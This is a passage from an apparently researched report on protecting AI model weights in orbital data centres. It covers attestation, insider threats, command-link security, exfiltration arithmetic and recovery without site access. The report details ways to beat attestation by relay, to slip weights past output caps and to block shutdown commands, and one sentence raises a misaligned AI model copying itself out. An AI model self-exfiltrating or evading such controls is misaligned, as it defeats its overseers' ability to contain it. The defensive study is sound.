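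The long window weakens the argument for the factor of two, because it now assumes that an attacker stays on each channel for 12 hours. Rezabek and colleagues reason that he can't move his equipment between stations faster than the satellite flies, and that each pass lasts only 5 to 10 minutes. This is convincing for a single pass, but 12 hours is enough to fly an antenna to another continent, and someone who intercepts the traffic by hacking a network might switch in seconds. If he could switch every three hours, he could intercept up to ten stations within the window, two at a time, which is more than the nine he needs even without any corrupt stations. A denser network of stations would shorten the window and make the assumption more plausible.

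A high threshold also makes it easier to block a certificate. Rezabek and colleagues describe a sparse network as having 8 to 12 stations. If 4 of 12 stations were corrupt, they could prevent the satellite from reaching nine endorsements by refusing to sign, since only 8 honest stations would remain.

Stations will also join and leave the group during a mission. Suppose the first group has 10 stations and a later one has 30. An attacker who takes over the original 10 controls only a third of the new group, but a newly launched satellite that knows only the old list would trust him. Space Fabric therefore has every station create a new key and delete its old key when the group changes. This protection depends on the honest stations deleting their old keys, which nobody can check from orbit.

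### Relays and blocked channels

Rezabek and colleagues also describe the limits of their protocol, the most serious of which is the *relay*. A station sends its greeting to the satellite, but the satellite's ordinary computer passes it down to a TEE on Earth, which prepares the answer and sends it back up. Because the station receives the answer from the satellite either way, it can't tell whether the TEE that answered is on board or on Earth unless it knows which TEE belongs in the satellite.

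The threat model assumes that a relay can't finish within the communication window, so any answer an honest station receives over a clean channel must have come from a computer on the satellite. That assumption is hard to believe. From 500 kilometres up, the extra trip to Earth and back adds as little as 3.3 milliseconds, while the satellite takes 100 to 400 milliseconds to produce a signature, so a station would have little chance of noticing the delay.

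The practical remedy is to register the secure elements before launch. A TEE on Earth then can't give an acceptable answer, because it doesn't have the registered chips. This is sensible, but the proof of location then depends largely on a list of chips and on trust that those chips flew, much as it would with the simple list of processors.

The endorsements still catch some kinds of cheating. An insider who registers a board in his own laboratory but has no control over the satellite couldn't collect enough endorsements for it. If he also controls the satellite's communications, he can relay the greetings to his board and get a valid certificate. A dishonest satellite owner could both register the board and relay the greetings. The developer renting space on that satellite most needs proof of location, but the protocol protects it least against the satellite's owner.

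The other basic limit is that an attacker who controls everything on the satellite except the TEE can cut the TEE off completely, and no protocol can then deliver a certificate. If the attacker controls the channels of all the stations, they can also get a certificate for a machine on Earth.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a counter in protected storage that the trusted execution environment (TEE) advances regularly, so that a gap would later reveal that someone had silenced the TEE. The counter can't restore contact, and until contact returns, the operator can't easily tell an attack from a broken radio. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the distance between stations to protect against an attacker who controls all the channels.

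The satellite also can't verify where a ground station is, since an attacker may control all the data that reaches the TEE. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because the satellite only needs to know which station it is talking to. They suggest wiring a GPS receiver directly to the TEE, which could then reject contacts that are impossible from its current position, though the receiver would be one more component to trust.

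### From a USB-sized prototype to an AI server

Rezabek and colleagues showed that their USB-sized prototype could produce reports and that Veraison, an open-source verifier, could check them. They didn't test the prototype in orbit, and their figures for collecting endorsements are estimates based on typical orbits and station networks.

The case for Space Fabric's security is also less formal than for some of the work on land. *Proof of Cloud* has a mathematical proof, and Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with an automated tool. Space Fabric has a written argument based on the assumption that there are no trojans before launch and no physical attacks after it. The researchers' employer gives them a reason to favour orbit, although they also published the limits that weaken their case.

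An AI server could use the same endorsement protocol, since most of it doesn't depend on a particular processor. Rezabek and colleagues name Intel's and AMD's technologies as candidates. But those processors rely on factory-installed secrets, so the owner would have to trust the manufacturer's attestation service, and be able to reach it, for the whole mission. The design also doesn't cover GPUs. A developer would need to tie the reports from dozens of GPUs, and from the switches between them, to the key that the stations endorsed. Nobody appears to have published a test of that combination.

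In a large fleet, satellites that already have certificates could endorse new satellites. This would reduce the wait for ground stations and make the 12-hour window unnecessary in some cases. It would also let mistakes spread, because a satellite with a false certificate could help certify others.

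## Insiders, ground stations and data links

Remote attestation can identify a machine and the software it started, but people on the ground choose and sign that software and send the satellite its commands. An attacker who bribes, threatens or impersonates one of them may not need to forge an attestation report.

### The insiders who remain

Forethought argues that orbital data centres remove physical access and insider threats "almost entirely", because a satellite has no staff, USB ports or maintenance visits. This is about right for technicians, but it overstates the reduction in threats from other insiders. Forethought also says the weak link is the ground segment, which consists of the stations, networks and staff that an operator uses to command a satellite and exchange data with it.

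| Insider | What one person might do | What could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Alter the hardware before sealing | Inspection by someone else before sealing |
| Command operator | Send harmful commands to one satellite or to the whole fleet | A second approval, which the satellite itself checks |
| Holder of a software-signing key | Approve a program that leaks the weights | Several keys with different holders, and independent builds of the program |
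| Administrator of the key service | Release the weights' key to another machine | A list of permitted machines that no one person can change |
| Ground-station worker | Record, delay or block traffic | Encryption from control room to satellite, which prevents reading but not blocking |

The holder of a signing key may be the most dangerous person on this list, because the programs she signs run where the weights are unencrypted. If she also persuades a colleague to add a malicious program's measurement to the expected values, perhaps by presenting it as a routine fix, the satellite will pass attestation while leaking the weights.

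Remote insiders can also do more damage at once. A dishonest operator may be able to send the same command to every satellite in a fleet, whereas a technician can tamper only with the racks she can reach. But everything the operator does passes through a computer that can log it, while a technician can tamper with hardware by hand without creating a log.

Many operators rent their ground stations, so some insiders work for neither the satellite's owner nor the AI developer. *Guardians of the Galaxy* (Abbasi, Falco and colleagues, 2025) reports on a seminar of 40 space and security experts, where a speaker from the European Space Agency warned that sharing ground infrastructure saves money but exposes a wide attack surface. Cloud companies now own some of this infrastructure. Help Net Security's *Rethinking AI security architectures beyond Earth* gives the example of AWS Ground Station, Amazon's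 service for managing satellites and their data from its data centres. The article also quotes Robert Byrne of the security company One Identity, who considers phishing and similar tricks the cheapest and most successful way into satellite control centres. He gives no figures, and his company sells protection against such attacks.

SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, could avoid relying on most of these outsiders. But nobody outside the company would have a reason to check its work, and a senior manager might have authority over the integrators, the operators and the people who sign the software.

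### Vetting and its limits

The SL5 Standard assigns every job one of five *sensitivity levels*, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. From SenL-3 up, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they also give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their references. SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights, who accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

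On land, one of the main privileges of SenL-5 is entering the secure area without an escort. For a satellite, the nearest equivalent is the power to command it or change its software, so anyone who holds a signing key should probably be at SenL-5, even if they never handle the weights. Outside developers get levels too, so at least some of a satellite builder's staff would have one.

Monitoring also increases with the level, from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of everything a custodian does on the most sensitive systems. If warning signs appear, the company can suspend the person's access. For a satellite, the company must also make it stop accepting that person's key, which may have to wait until the next contact. Vetting can't cover the other kind of insider that Thiergart and colleagues describe, a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself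 out.

They concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough for SL5 without government help. An employer can check an applicant's questionnaire only against sources it may lawfully use, and an intelligence service that plants an applicant will prepare a cover story that matches those sources.

The law can also make vetting harder. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that in California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that commissions an investigative report on someone must tell them the nature and scope of the inquiry and get their written permission. The person can also request a copy of the report. An expert on economic espionage told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment.

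A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists personnel vetting among the ways US agencies may help AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. This would address part of the problem that Thiergart and colleagues describe, but mainly for staff in the United States. A satellite operator wants ground stations around the world, and the draft has not settled how to screen non-US citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. It seems safer to design the system so that station workers never hold a key or see readable data, and to reserve the strictest vetting for the few people who do.

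### Two approvals for one command

The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations, a rule called *dual authorization*, as a safeguard in case vetting fails. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights. The NIST guidance behind the rule suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

A two-person approval rule is harder to bypass if the satellite checks the approvals itself. If a server in the control room counts them and then sends an ordinary command, an intruder who takes over that server can skip the count. Taking over the server isn't enough if the satellite requires two signatures made with keys on separate devices. But the satellite might then become unusable if one key holder lost her key. To prevent this, the owner could register five keys before launch and let any two authorise a command. The satellite would remain usable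 after the loss of three keys, though an attacker could choose which two of the five key holders to recruit.

Short contact times don't prevent dual authorization of planned commands, because both people can sign hours before the satellite comes into view. Emergencies are harder, and the NIST guidance warns about requiring dual authorization when someone has to respond immediately.

Two signatures also don't help much if the second person can't judge what she is signing. A command to release a key is easy to understand, but both signers could miss malicious code in an update with thousands of changed lines. The second signer must also be independent of the first. When different companies own the satellite and the model, each can hold one of the keys, and an attacker has to corrupt both companies. A company that owns both has no obvious partner to hold the second key, and both signers may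 report to the same manager.

### The attack on KA-SAT

The best-documented attack on a satellite operator's ground network took place on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The target was the network serving KA-SAT, a geostationary satellite that provides broadband in Europe. Viasat, which owns the satellite, says in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* that the attacker got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff connect to an internal network from outside. The attacker then moved through the trusted part of the network to the segment staff used to manage the service.

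From there the attacker sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory so they could no longer connect, and large numbers dropped off the network within about 45 minutes. The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The Stack's *Viasat attack caused by misconfigured VPN* reports that more than 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring.

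Viasat found no evidence that the attacker interfered with the satellite, read customers' data or altered the modems' software, and it doesn't mention an insider. Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary, was running that part of the network under a temporary agreement because Viasat had bought the business less than a year earlier.

Viasat had an obvious interest in how the attack was described, and BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* points out that Viasat's overview contains no logs or technical indicators that outsiders could check. But two independent investigations described in Aerospace America, one by a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and one by a researcher who examined an attacked modem, agree that the attacker entered through the VPN. Britain, the EU and the United States attributed the operation to Russia.

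The method used against KA-SAT would also apply to an AI satellite, although KA-SAT is a poor model of one. It began service in 2011, its computers didn't run AI models, and the attacker wanted to interrupt a service, not steal a file. The modems accepted the attacker's commands because they came from a trusted network. Encrypting the radio link would not have helped, since the attacker was already inside that network. Requiring a second signature on commands might have stopped the attack, provided that the two signing keys weren't both on the same network.

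### Flaws in satellite software and radio links

The command path is also the main digital way into the spacecraft, according to Thummala and colleagues. An intruder who gets in through the radio may be able to reach most of the other systems. Abbasi and colleagues report that many spacecraft connect their parts through shared internal channels that don't verify who sent a message. Designers accepted this because they assumed that attackers could never get inside. An AI satellite receives requests from unknown customers all day, so the computer that answers them should not share an unprotected channel with the one that executes spacecraft commands.

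Few studies have examined real satellite software, because manufacturers rarely release it. In *Space Odyssey* (2023), Willbold, Abbasi and others analysed the software of three small research satellites and found flaws that could let an attacker take control. *SatBleed* (2026) covers ready-made radio modules for small satellites, including products from GomSpace and the Libre Space Foundation. The researchers took the modules' software apart, tested it, and found vulnerabilities in both the code and the design. A flaw in such a module can affect every mission that uses it. These results are most relevant to startups that buy ready-made radios. They are weak evidence about SpaceX, whose satellites are larger and whose software outsiders have not examined in the same way.

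Attackers look for satellites to break into. The seminar that Abbasi and colleagues describe included a talk on HoneySat, a decoy that imitates a CubeSat mission. Its designers left it on the internet for several months and recorded real attackers trying to use it. The summary of the talk doesn't identify the attackers or describe how skilled they were.

Eavesdropping on older satellites takes even less skill. For the 2025 paper *Don't Look Up*, researchers from the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Maryland used about $800 of consumer equipment on a San Diego rooftop to receive signals from geostationary satellites. Roughly half of the signals they examined carried unencrypted traffic, including mobile phone calls and military communications.

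Unencrypted satellite traffic has long been a problem. *SOK* (2020), a review of satellite security research, notes that one geostationary signal can cover a continent, yet many satellite internet providers sent sensitive customer traffic unencrypted. Providers speed up these links by manipulating the traffic, so ordinary encryption can slow them badly. Ignorance of the problem was probably not the main cause, since James Pavur, a researcher quoted in *Space Cybersecurity Norms* (2023), thought that satellite companies generally knew their traffic was unencrypted but did not know whether the law required them to protect it.

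Most of these satellites simply relay other people's signals. An AI satellite in low orbit covers a much smaller area, and its owner can encrypt everything from the start. The researchers found operators who hadn't used encryption and didn't break any themselves, so an AI developer has reason to check a satellite company's links instead of assuming they are safe.

### How long a model takes to send

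Once an intruder can read the weights on a satellite, he still has to send them to Earth. The time this takes is

time = file size / usable rate

where the usable rate is the speed of the link multiplied by the share of time it is available. Thummala and colleagues show how the orbit sets that share for a single ground station. The station can see a satellite up to an angle ψ, measured from the centre of the Earth, on either side:

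cos ψ = Earth's radius / (Earth's radius + altitude)

At an altitude of 500 kilometres, a satellite is in view of a ground station for at most 44 of the 360 degrees of its orbit. One orbit takes about 95 minutes, which gives 11.6 minutes of contact if the satellite passes directly overhead. Links work poorly near the horizon, so ten minutes is more realistic.

The table applies this to a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The CubeSat's rate and contact time come from an example by Thummala and colleagues of sending data up to the satellite. The other rates are illustrative.

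| Link | Time in contact | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| CubeSat radio, 9.6 kilobits per second | 10 minutes a day | About 3,800 years |
| Radio, 10 megabits per second | 10 minutes in every 90 | About 83 days |
| Radio, 1 gigabit per second | 10 minutes in every 90 | 20 hours |
| Laser, 100 gigabits per second | Continuous | 80 seconds |

A slow radio is therefore a real obstacle to theft, but the satellites companies plan to build will also have faster links. Forethought puts today's commercial laser links between satellites at 1 to 100 gigabits per second, and Google hopes for 1 to 2 terabits per second between satellites that fly close together. An undersea site with a fibre-optic cable also belongs near the bottom of the table.

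### The cap on outgoing data

The SL5 Standard's hardware limit on outgoing traffic deliberately keeps the link slow. Software can't override it, and it works even if nobody notices the theft. On a satellite, the limit could sit between the AI computer and the communications equipment, so the lasers could still relay other satellites' traffic at full speed. The builder would have to set the limit before launch. Letting operators raise it from the ground would be more convenient, but anyone who took over the ground network could then raise it too.

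Thiergart and colleagues state that this depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to leave. That may be true of a satellite that writes text. Suppose it produces 100,000 tokens per second for all its customers, at about 4 bytes each. It then needs 3.2 megabits per second. If the cap is set at that rate, a thief who replaced every answer with pieces of the model would need 29 days to send 1 terabyte, and customers would complain within minutes. If the thief could hide the pieces in 1% of the traffic, sending them would take about eight years, longer than the satellite is likely to work.

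Other cases leave little or no margin. If customers use only half of the permitted rate, the thief can use the other half without disturbing anyone and finish in about two months, unless someone counts the bytes, which Thiergart and colleagues recommend in addition to the cap. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one byte would halve all of these times but somewhat reduce the quality of the model's answers. Video would allow even faster theft, because a satellite that sent 1,000 streams at 5 megabits per second each would need a cap of at least 5 gigabits per second, which would let 1 terabyte out in 27 minutes.

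A large fleet weakens the cap too. If 100 satellites hold the same model and run the same flawed software, a thief can take a different hundredth of the model from each. At 3.2 megabits per second per satellite, the theft would take about seven hours instead of 29 days. The owner would have to limit the fleet's total traffic, but hardware on one satellite can't measure what the others are sending. Ground stations could measure the total, but only for traffic that passes through them, and a thief might receive the data with his own antenna.

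Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the data that has to leave the facility, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before sending them. These methods suit a company's internal research better than a public service, where customers want the whole answer.

Training a model across satellites conflicts with the cap because any link fast enough for ordinary training is also fast enough to steal the model. In the usual method, the machines exchange updates about as large as the model itself at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 2 terabytes, which would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link and 8 seconds at the fastest rate Google hopes for. Under a cap that made stealing the model take a month, one exchange would also take about a month. Developers can reduce this traffic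 by compressing the updates and exchanging them less often.

### What encryption can and can't replace

A satellite receives every command and update by radio or laser, so it cannot have the standard's air gap or protected cabling. The operator has to rely on link encryption.

Good encryption serves much of the cabling's purpose, since someone who records the signal can't read it. If the satellite also authenticates every message and rejects repeated ones, an outsider can't forge a command or replay an old one. Abbasi and colleagues explain that an attacker could record traffic now and decrypt it with a future quantum computer, which threatens information that must stay secret for decades. Weights are less exposed because a model loses most of its value within years, and an operator can reduce the risk further by using one of the quantum-resistant methods NIST has already standardised.

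Encryption protects data between two endpoints, but it does not restore the air gap, because an attacker who controls either endpoint can bypass that protection, as happened on KA-SAT. A receiver also has to process part of every incoming signal before it can tell whether the message is genuine, so anyone with a transmitter may be able to exploit a flaw in that step. A satellite passes over many countries, and Thummala and colleagues note that a hostile transmitter may be in view at the same time as an authorised station.

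Alarms on cabling can reveal a tap, but an operator cannot tell when a distant antenna is recording an encrypted radio signal. Even without decrypting the signal, an eavesdropper learns when the satellite communicates and how much it sends, unless the operator pads the traffic.

Encryption also does not prevent an attacker from jamming the link. According to Forethought, Iranian jamming of SpaceX's Starlink service in 2026 raised packet loss above 80%. SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10% in some areas but never fully restored the service. Jamming does not reveal the weights, but it could delay an order to shut down a satellite that was leaking them through another link.

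The draft sets commercial encryptors as its minimum, but the US National Security Agency certifies stronger "Type 1" devices for government use, which Thiergart and colleagues say may be preferable if the government cooperates. The draft also requires two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers. Such devices normally block all traffic when they fail, since letting it through unencrypted would be unsafe, so the failure of either one cuts the link. If each had a 5% chance of failing during the mission, the chance of losing the link would be nearly 10%. This problem is much worse in orbit, because a data centre on land can replace a failed encryptor the same day, while a satellite needs spare pairs on board. Each spare pair also gives an attacker who knows a flaw in both products another way in.

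## Incident response and retirement without site access

When a satellite sends a warning, its operator has to find the cause, limit the damage and get the satellite running again, and must do all of this over links that an attacker may also be using. Guides to incident response usually divide this work into phases, and in a data centre people do some of the work by hand in nearly every phase.

| Phase | What staff can do in a data centre | What remains after sealing |
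|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice an open door or an unfamiliar cable | Sensor readings and signed reports |
| Diagnose | Copy a disk, or take a board to a laboratory | Logs, self-tests and comparison with other machines |
| Contain | Unplug the machine | Withhold keys, send commands, or stop carrying its traffic |
| Remove | Wipe the disk or replace the part | Restart from a protected copy of the software, with any hidden device still in place |
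| Recover | Install a spare the same day | Use spare capacity already on board, or launch a new satellite |
| Learn | Keep the machine as evidence | Records that reached the ground in time |

The closest published guidance for space is a playbook from the seminar that Abbasi and colleagues describe. Under it, operators should first revoke and replace keys, then shut down individual subsystems, and only then isolate larger parts of the spacecraft. Each step should leave them able to observe and command the satellite, and should do no harm if the incident turns out to have a natural cause. Eventually, they replace whatever they can't reach. The playbook is meant to keep a mission going, so it doesn't cover secret model weights that may be worth more than the satellite.

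Guidance for AI has the opposite gap. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US agency CISA, mainly explains how companies can share information about attacks and doesn't cover machines that nobody can visit. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted put better incident-response playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. For now, the operator of an AI satellite would have to write its own playbook.

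### How long a response takes

Thummala and colleagues give a simple lower bound for a satellite in low orbit that depends on one ground station:

response time ≥ one orbit + time for analysis + one orbit

If a problem starts just after the satellite passes out of view, data about it reaches the ground roughly one orbit later, and the reply usually has to wait for another pass. With 90-minute orbits and two hours of analysis, the response takes at least five hours. A thief with a continuous 1-gigabit-per-second link could copy a terabyte in less than half that time. A cap of 3.2 megabits per second would limit the thief to about 7 gigabytes in five hours. Laser links via other satellites shorten the wait for a pass but don't speed up the analysis.

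### Telling radiation from tampering

Radiation causes sudden errors in chips and damages them gradually. Google measured both effects on its Trillium TPU by running the chip and its host computer in a proton beam. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the first published radiation results for a high-performance AI chip.

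A well-shielded chip in the planned orbit should absorb about 150 rad of radiation a year, or 750 rad over the five-year mission. In tests, the chip's stacked memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but nothing failed permanently from accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rad. The hardware should therefore survive the mission.

Temporary errors were much more common. The last two columns below are illustrative. They apply Google's measurements to a dose of 150 rad a year and to a satellite with 72 AI chips and 36 host processors. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) gives those chip and processor counts for Nvidia's orbital rack.

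| Error | Dose per error in the test | Per chip or host each year | Per satellite each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result without any warning | 14 to 20 rad | 7.5 to 10 | 540 to 750 |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rad | 3.4 | About 245 |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | About 2 |
| Crash of the host computer | 450 rad for its processor, 400 for its memory | 0.7 | About 25 |

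Nvidia's chips may behave quite differently from Google's, and protons are only part of the radiation in orbit. GeekRadar points out that Nvidia's public notes describe how the rack recovers from particle strikes but include no sustained performance results from a satellite. The first operator will therefore have to learn the normal error rate in flight. If someone tampered with the hardware before launch, the operator would learn to treat the effects as normal.

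An error or two a day among millions of answers hardly matters to customers, but an investigator has to consider whether an attacker caused each one. The evidence is also incomplete. Google couldn't count the memory errors that its chip corrected, because the memory's firmware reports them only above a threshold that the memory maker sets and the user can't change.

Some radiation faults look like an attack. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, irradiated a small AI processor while it repeatedly classified a set of ten images. It stopped working seven times, and the researchers restored it with two program restarts, four reboots or resets, and one power-cycling sequence. Twice it kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer case, it returned the same category for 39 images in a row at its normal speed, although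 none of the ten images belonged to that category. The system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. An operator who saw this in orbit might reasonably suspect that someone had replaced the model. The fault disappeared when the researchers reloaded the chip's configuration on schedule, so they could no longer examine it.

Investigators can't tell radiation damage from tampering by counting the flipped bits, because radiation can flip several bits at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. One particle can also disturb a cluster of neighbouring cells in the stacked memory that chips like the H100 use for weights, according to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026).

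Keys are a better place to look for tampering because they are so small. Thummala and colleagues warn that one flipped bit in a key makes a satellite reject valid commands, and that a flipped bit in the setting that requires authentication could make it accept forged ones. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) cites a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day in low orbit. At that rate, 5.8 terabytes of memory would have about 23,000 flips a day, most of which error correction should repair, while a 256-bit key would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of a single flip in five years. An altered key is therefore suspicious in calm conditions, but during an extreme solar event in geostationary orbit, where the rate can briefly reach one flip per hundred bits per day, two or three of the key's bits could flip in a day.

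Location and timing also help distinguish radiation faults from attacks. Radiation faults should cluster over the South Atlantic, where the inner radiation belt comes closest to Earth, and during solar storms. Abbasi and colleagues want detectors to account for these conditions, but warn that an attacker could strike during a storm so that operators attribute the faults to radiation. Repetition is stronger evidence against radiation, because random particles won't cause the same error in the same place on twenty satellites. Such a pattern means either an attack or an ordinary software bug.

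### Recovery that destroys the evidence

Spacecraft usually handle faults by correcting the error or restarting, whatever the cause. This keeps the satellite working but may erase the only trace of an intruder. Abbasi and colleagues call for a log that survives restarts, a record of every automatic correction, and a way to send this evidence to the ground in small pieces over several passes. If the satellite holds model weights, the log should be in a component that the main computer can add to but not rewrite, so that an intruder on the main computer can't edit it.

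Even good logs are a poor substitute for examining the machine. After the attack on KA-SAT's ground network, according to Thummala and colleagues, investigators had damaged modems shipped from several countries to read their memory directly, and they still weren't sure how far to trust what they found. An AI satellite's operator can't retrieve the hardware at all. It could keep an identical unit from the same batch on the ground and take that apart instead, which might reveal a change made to the whole batch, but not one made to a single board.

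### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose, as an illustration, that an operator has 1,000 sealed modules, and that each produces one false tamper alarm every 200 years on average. The fleet then has 1,000 / 200 = 5 false alarms a year. Suppose also that real tampering happens once a century across the whole fleet, and that the sensors always catch it. The share of alarms that are real is

0.01 / (0.01 + 5) ≈ 0.2%

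so about 500 false alarms occur for every real one. A false-alarm rate this low would itself be an achievement. On Google's figures, radiation causes about 12 silent or uncorrectable errors per chip each year. If the alarm software mistook just one in 2,400 of them for tampering, a single-chip module would already reach one false alarm in 200 years.

People who receive 500 false alarms in a row stop believing them, which is a good reason to let a machine erase the key without human approval. Almost all of these erasures will still be false alarms, and whether that is acceptable depends on what each one costs. If the owner can send a new key after an investigation, each false alarm might cost $100,000 in lost service, or $50 million for all 500, which is cheap insurance for a frontier model. If erasure permanently disables a $10 million module, 500 false alarms cost $5 billion.

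Even permanent erasure would disable only five modules a year, or 0.5% of the fleet, while Forethought expects ordinary failures to disable 9%. An operator that can afford to fly AI computers could probably tolerate that loss. Simultaneous alarms are the more serious danger. One solar storm or faulty software update could trigger alarms in hundreds of modules on the same day, and an attacker who learned how to set off the sensors could do the same deliberately.

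Requiring two different sensors to agree would prevent most random false alarms, but an intruder would then have to defeat only one of them. Changing the response according to circumstances may work better. Suppose an unknown spacecraft stays beside a module for two weeks, and one such visit in a hundred is an attempt to tamper. The chance of a false alarm during those two weeks is about 0.02%, so an alarm in that period is about 98% likely to be real. The satellite could erase its key immediately if an alarm occurred during a visit, and wait for confirmation at other times. It would need reliable tracking data to choose between these responses, and this approach wouldn't help against a device installed before launch.

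### Containing a machine that nobody can unplug

The most dependable measures for containing a compromised satellite are taken on other machines. The operator can remove the satellite from the key service's list, so that neither it nor an impostor using its stolen signing key can obtain the weights again. Other satellites can stop relaying its traffic. Both measures work even if an intruder controls the satellite completely, although a thief may still receive data directly from it with his own antenna.

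To stop a model that is already running, the operator has to order the machine to erase its copy or switch off its AI processors, and an intruder may block the order. An order to a separate power controller, which has its own link to the radio and checks signatures itself, would be harder to block than one to the main computer. Undersea sites powered by cable have a simpler option, because staff on shore can cut the power.

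None of these measures can undo a theft of the weights. A thief who has the old key and a copy of the weights encrypted with it can still decrypt them after the operator changes the key on the satellite. The operator often can't tell whether a thief has both. If a hardware counter shows that only 40 gigabytes have left the satellite since the last trustworthy check, nobody can have downloaded a one-terabyte model from it since then. But a thief who recorded the encrypted weights as they were sent up needed to steal only the 32-byte key. After a serious intrusion, a cautious developer would have to treat the model as stolen and protect the next one with new keys on machines it still trusts.

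### If the attacker blocks the command link

An intruder in the ground network, or someone with a strong enough jammer, may be able to block every command to the satellite. The operator then can't revoke anything on board. One solution is to give the satellite a key that expires. A timer outside the main computer erases the key unless it receives a fresh, signed permission at regular intervals, so the operator can shut down the model by withholding that permission.

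CIDER, a 2019 research system developed partly at Microsoft, used a similar timer for small connected devices. The timer restarts a device into protected recovery software unless a server keeps sending signed permission to wait. Software on the device can't switch the timer off. CIDER recovered devices even after attackers had taken control of their main software. It was built for devices that normally stay online, and nobody appears to have published a test of the idea on an AI satellite.

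The longer each permission lasts, the more a thief can copy before it expires. With a 24-hour limit, a thief who blocked the link just after a renewal would have a day to copy the weights. At 3.2 megabits per second he could take about 35 gigabytes of a one-terabyte file, but at 1 gigabit per second he could take all of it in under three hours. A one-hour limit would reduce the loss, but anyone who could jam the satellite for an hour could then shut down its model. Storing a backup of the weights on board, encrypted with a key that the operator holds on the ground, would at least make the shutdown temporary.

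A satellite can also stop responding to commands without being attacked. In April 2010, the communications satellite Galaxy 15 did so but kept transmitting while it drifted along the geostationary belt. Its owner, Intelsat, tried for months to switch it off. The satellite then lost its lock on the Sun, its battery ran down, and its command unit restarted, so that by the end of December it was accepting commands again. A compromised AI satellite in the same condition could have leaked data for more than eight months. A timer that cut the power after a few days without contact would have stopped the transmissions much sooner.

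### Restarting from a protected copy

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) set out three principles for the firmware that starts a computer and controls its parts. The machine should protect this firmware and its important settings from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur anyway, and restore a good version. A root of trust for recovery carries out the restoration, so that it doesn't depend on the software that has failed.

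The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, has developed requirements for building automatic recovery into small components. A latch locks part of the memory until the next restart, so an intruder who takes over later can't alter the recovery software stored there. A watchdog timer forces that restart. Together they guarantee that trusted code will eventually run again without anyone pressing a button. The golden image in the AegisSat design by Li and colleagues follows the same principle.

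Recovery of this kind works well against malicious software, but it can't remove a hidden device, repair a flaw in a boot ROM, or replace a stolen secret in a chip's fuses. Thummala and colleagues also warn that operators may be unable to tell whether they have restored a trustworthy state or merely got the satellite working again. A fresh attestation report only partly answers that question. The operator should also find out how the intruder got in before sending the key to the weights again, because the restored software may contain the same flaw.

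### What remote repair has achieved

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows how badly remote repair can fail. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its Falcon software, which runs in the Windows kernel to watch for attacks. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they started. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that couldn't finish starting had no way to download the correction. Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices.

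In most cases somebody had to start the computer in a limited mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key. Some machines recovered after as many as 15 restarts because they downloaded the corrected file before crashing. Administrators could repair many virtual machines remotely by attaching their disks to a working computer. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows sensors were back online after six days. The remaining machines had to wait for a technician, which would not be possible on a satellite.

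Most of the computers disabled in the CrowdStrike outage lacked the separate recovery system that a well-designed satellite has for when its main software fails. Signature checks wouldn't have stopped the faulty update, because it came from a trusted supplier through an approved channel. The best protection is to update one satellite first and wait before updating the rest. After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for the type of file that caused it. But waiting leaves the other satellites exposed when the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

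Voyager 1 shows that engineers can sometimes repair a computer they cannot reach. In November 2023 the space probe, launched in 1977, began sending unreadable data from more than 24 billion kilometres away. A signal took about 22.5 hours to reach it. Engineers had the probe send back the contents of one computer's memory, traced the fault to a single failed chip that held about 3% of that memory, and moved the affected code to other locations. Readable data about the probe's condition returned in April 2024. The repair worked because Voyager still accepted commands, its software was small enough for people to understand in detail, and nobody was working against the engineers. An AI server meets all three conditions less well than Voyager did, and an attack by definition rules out the last.

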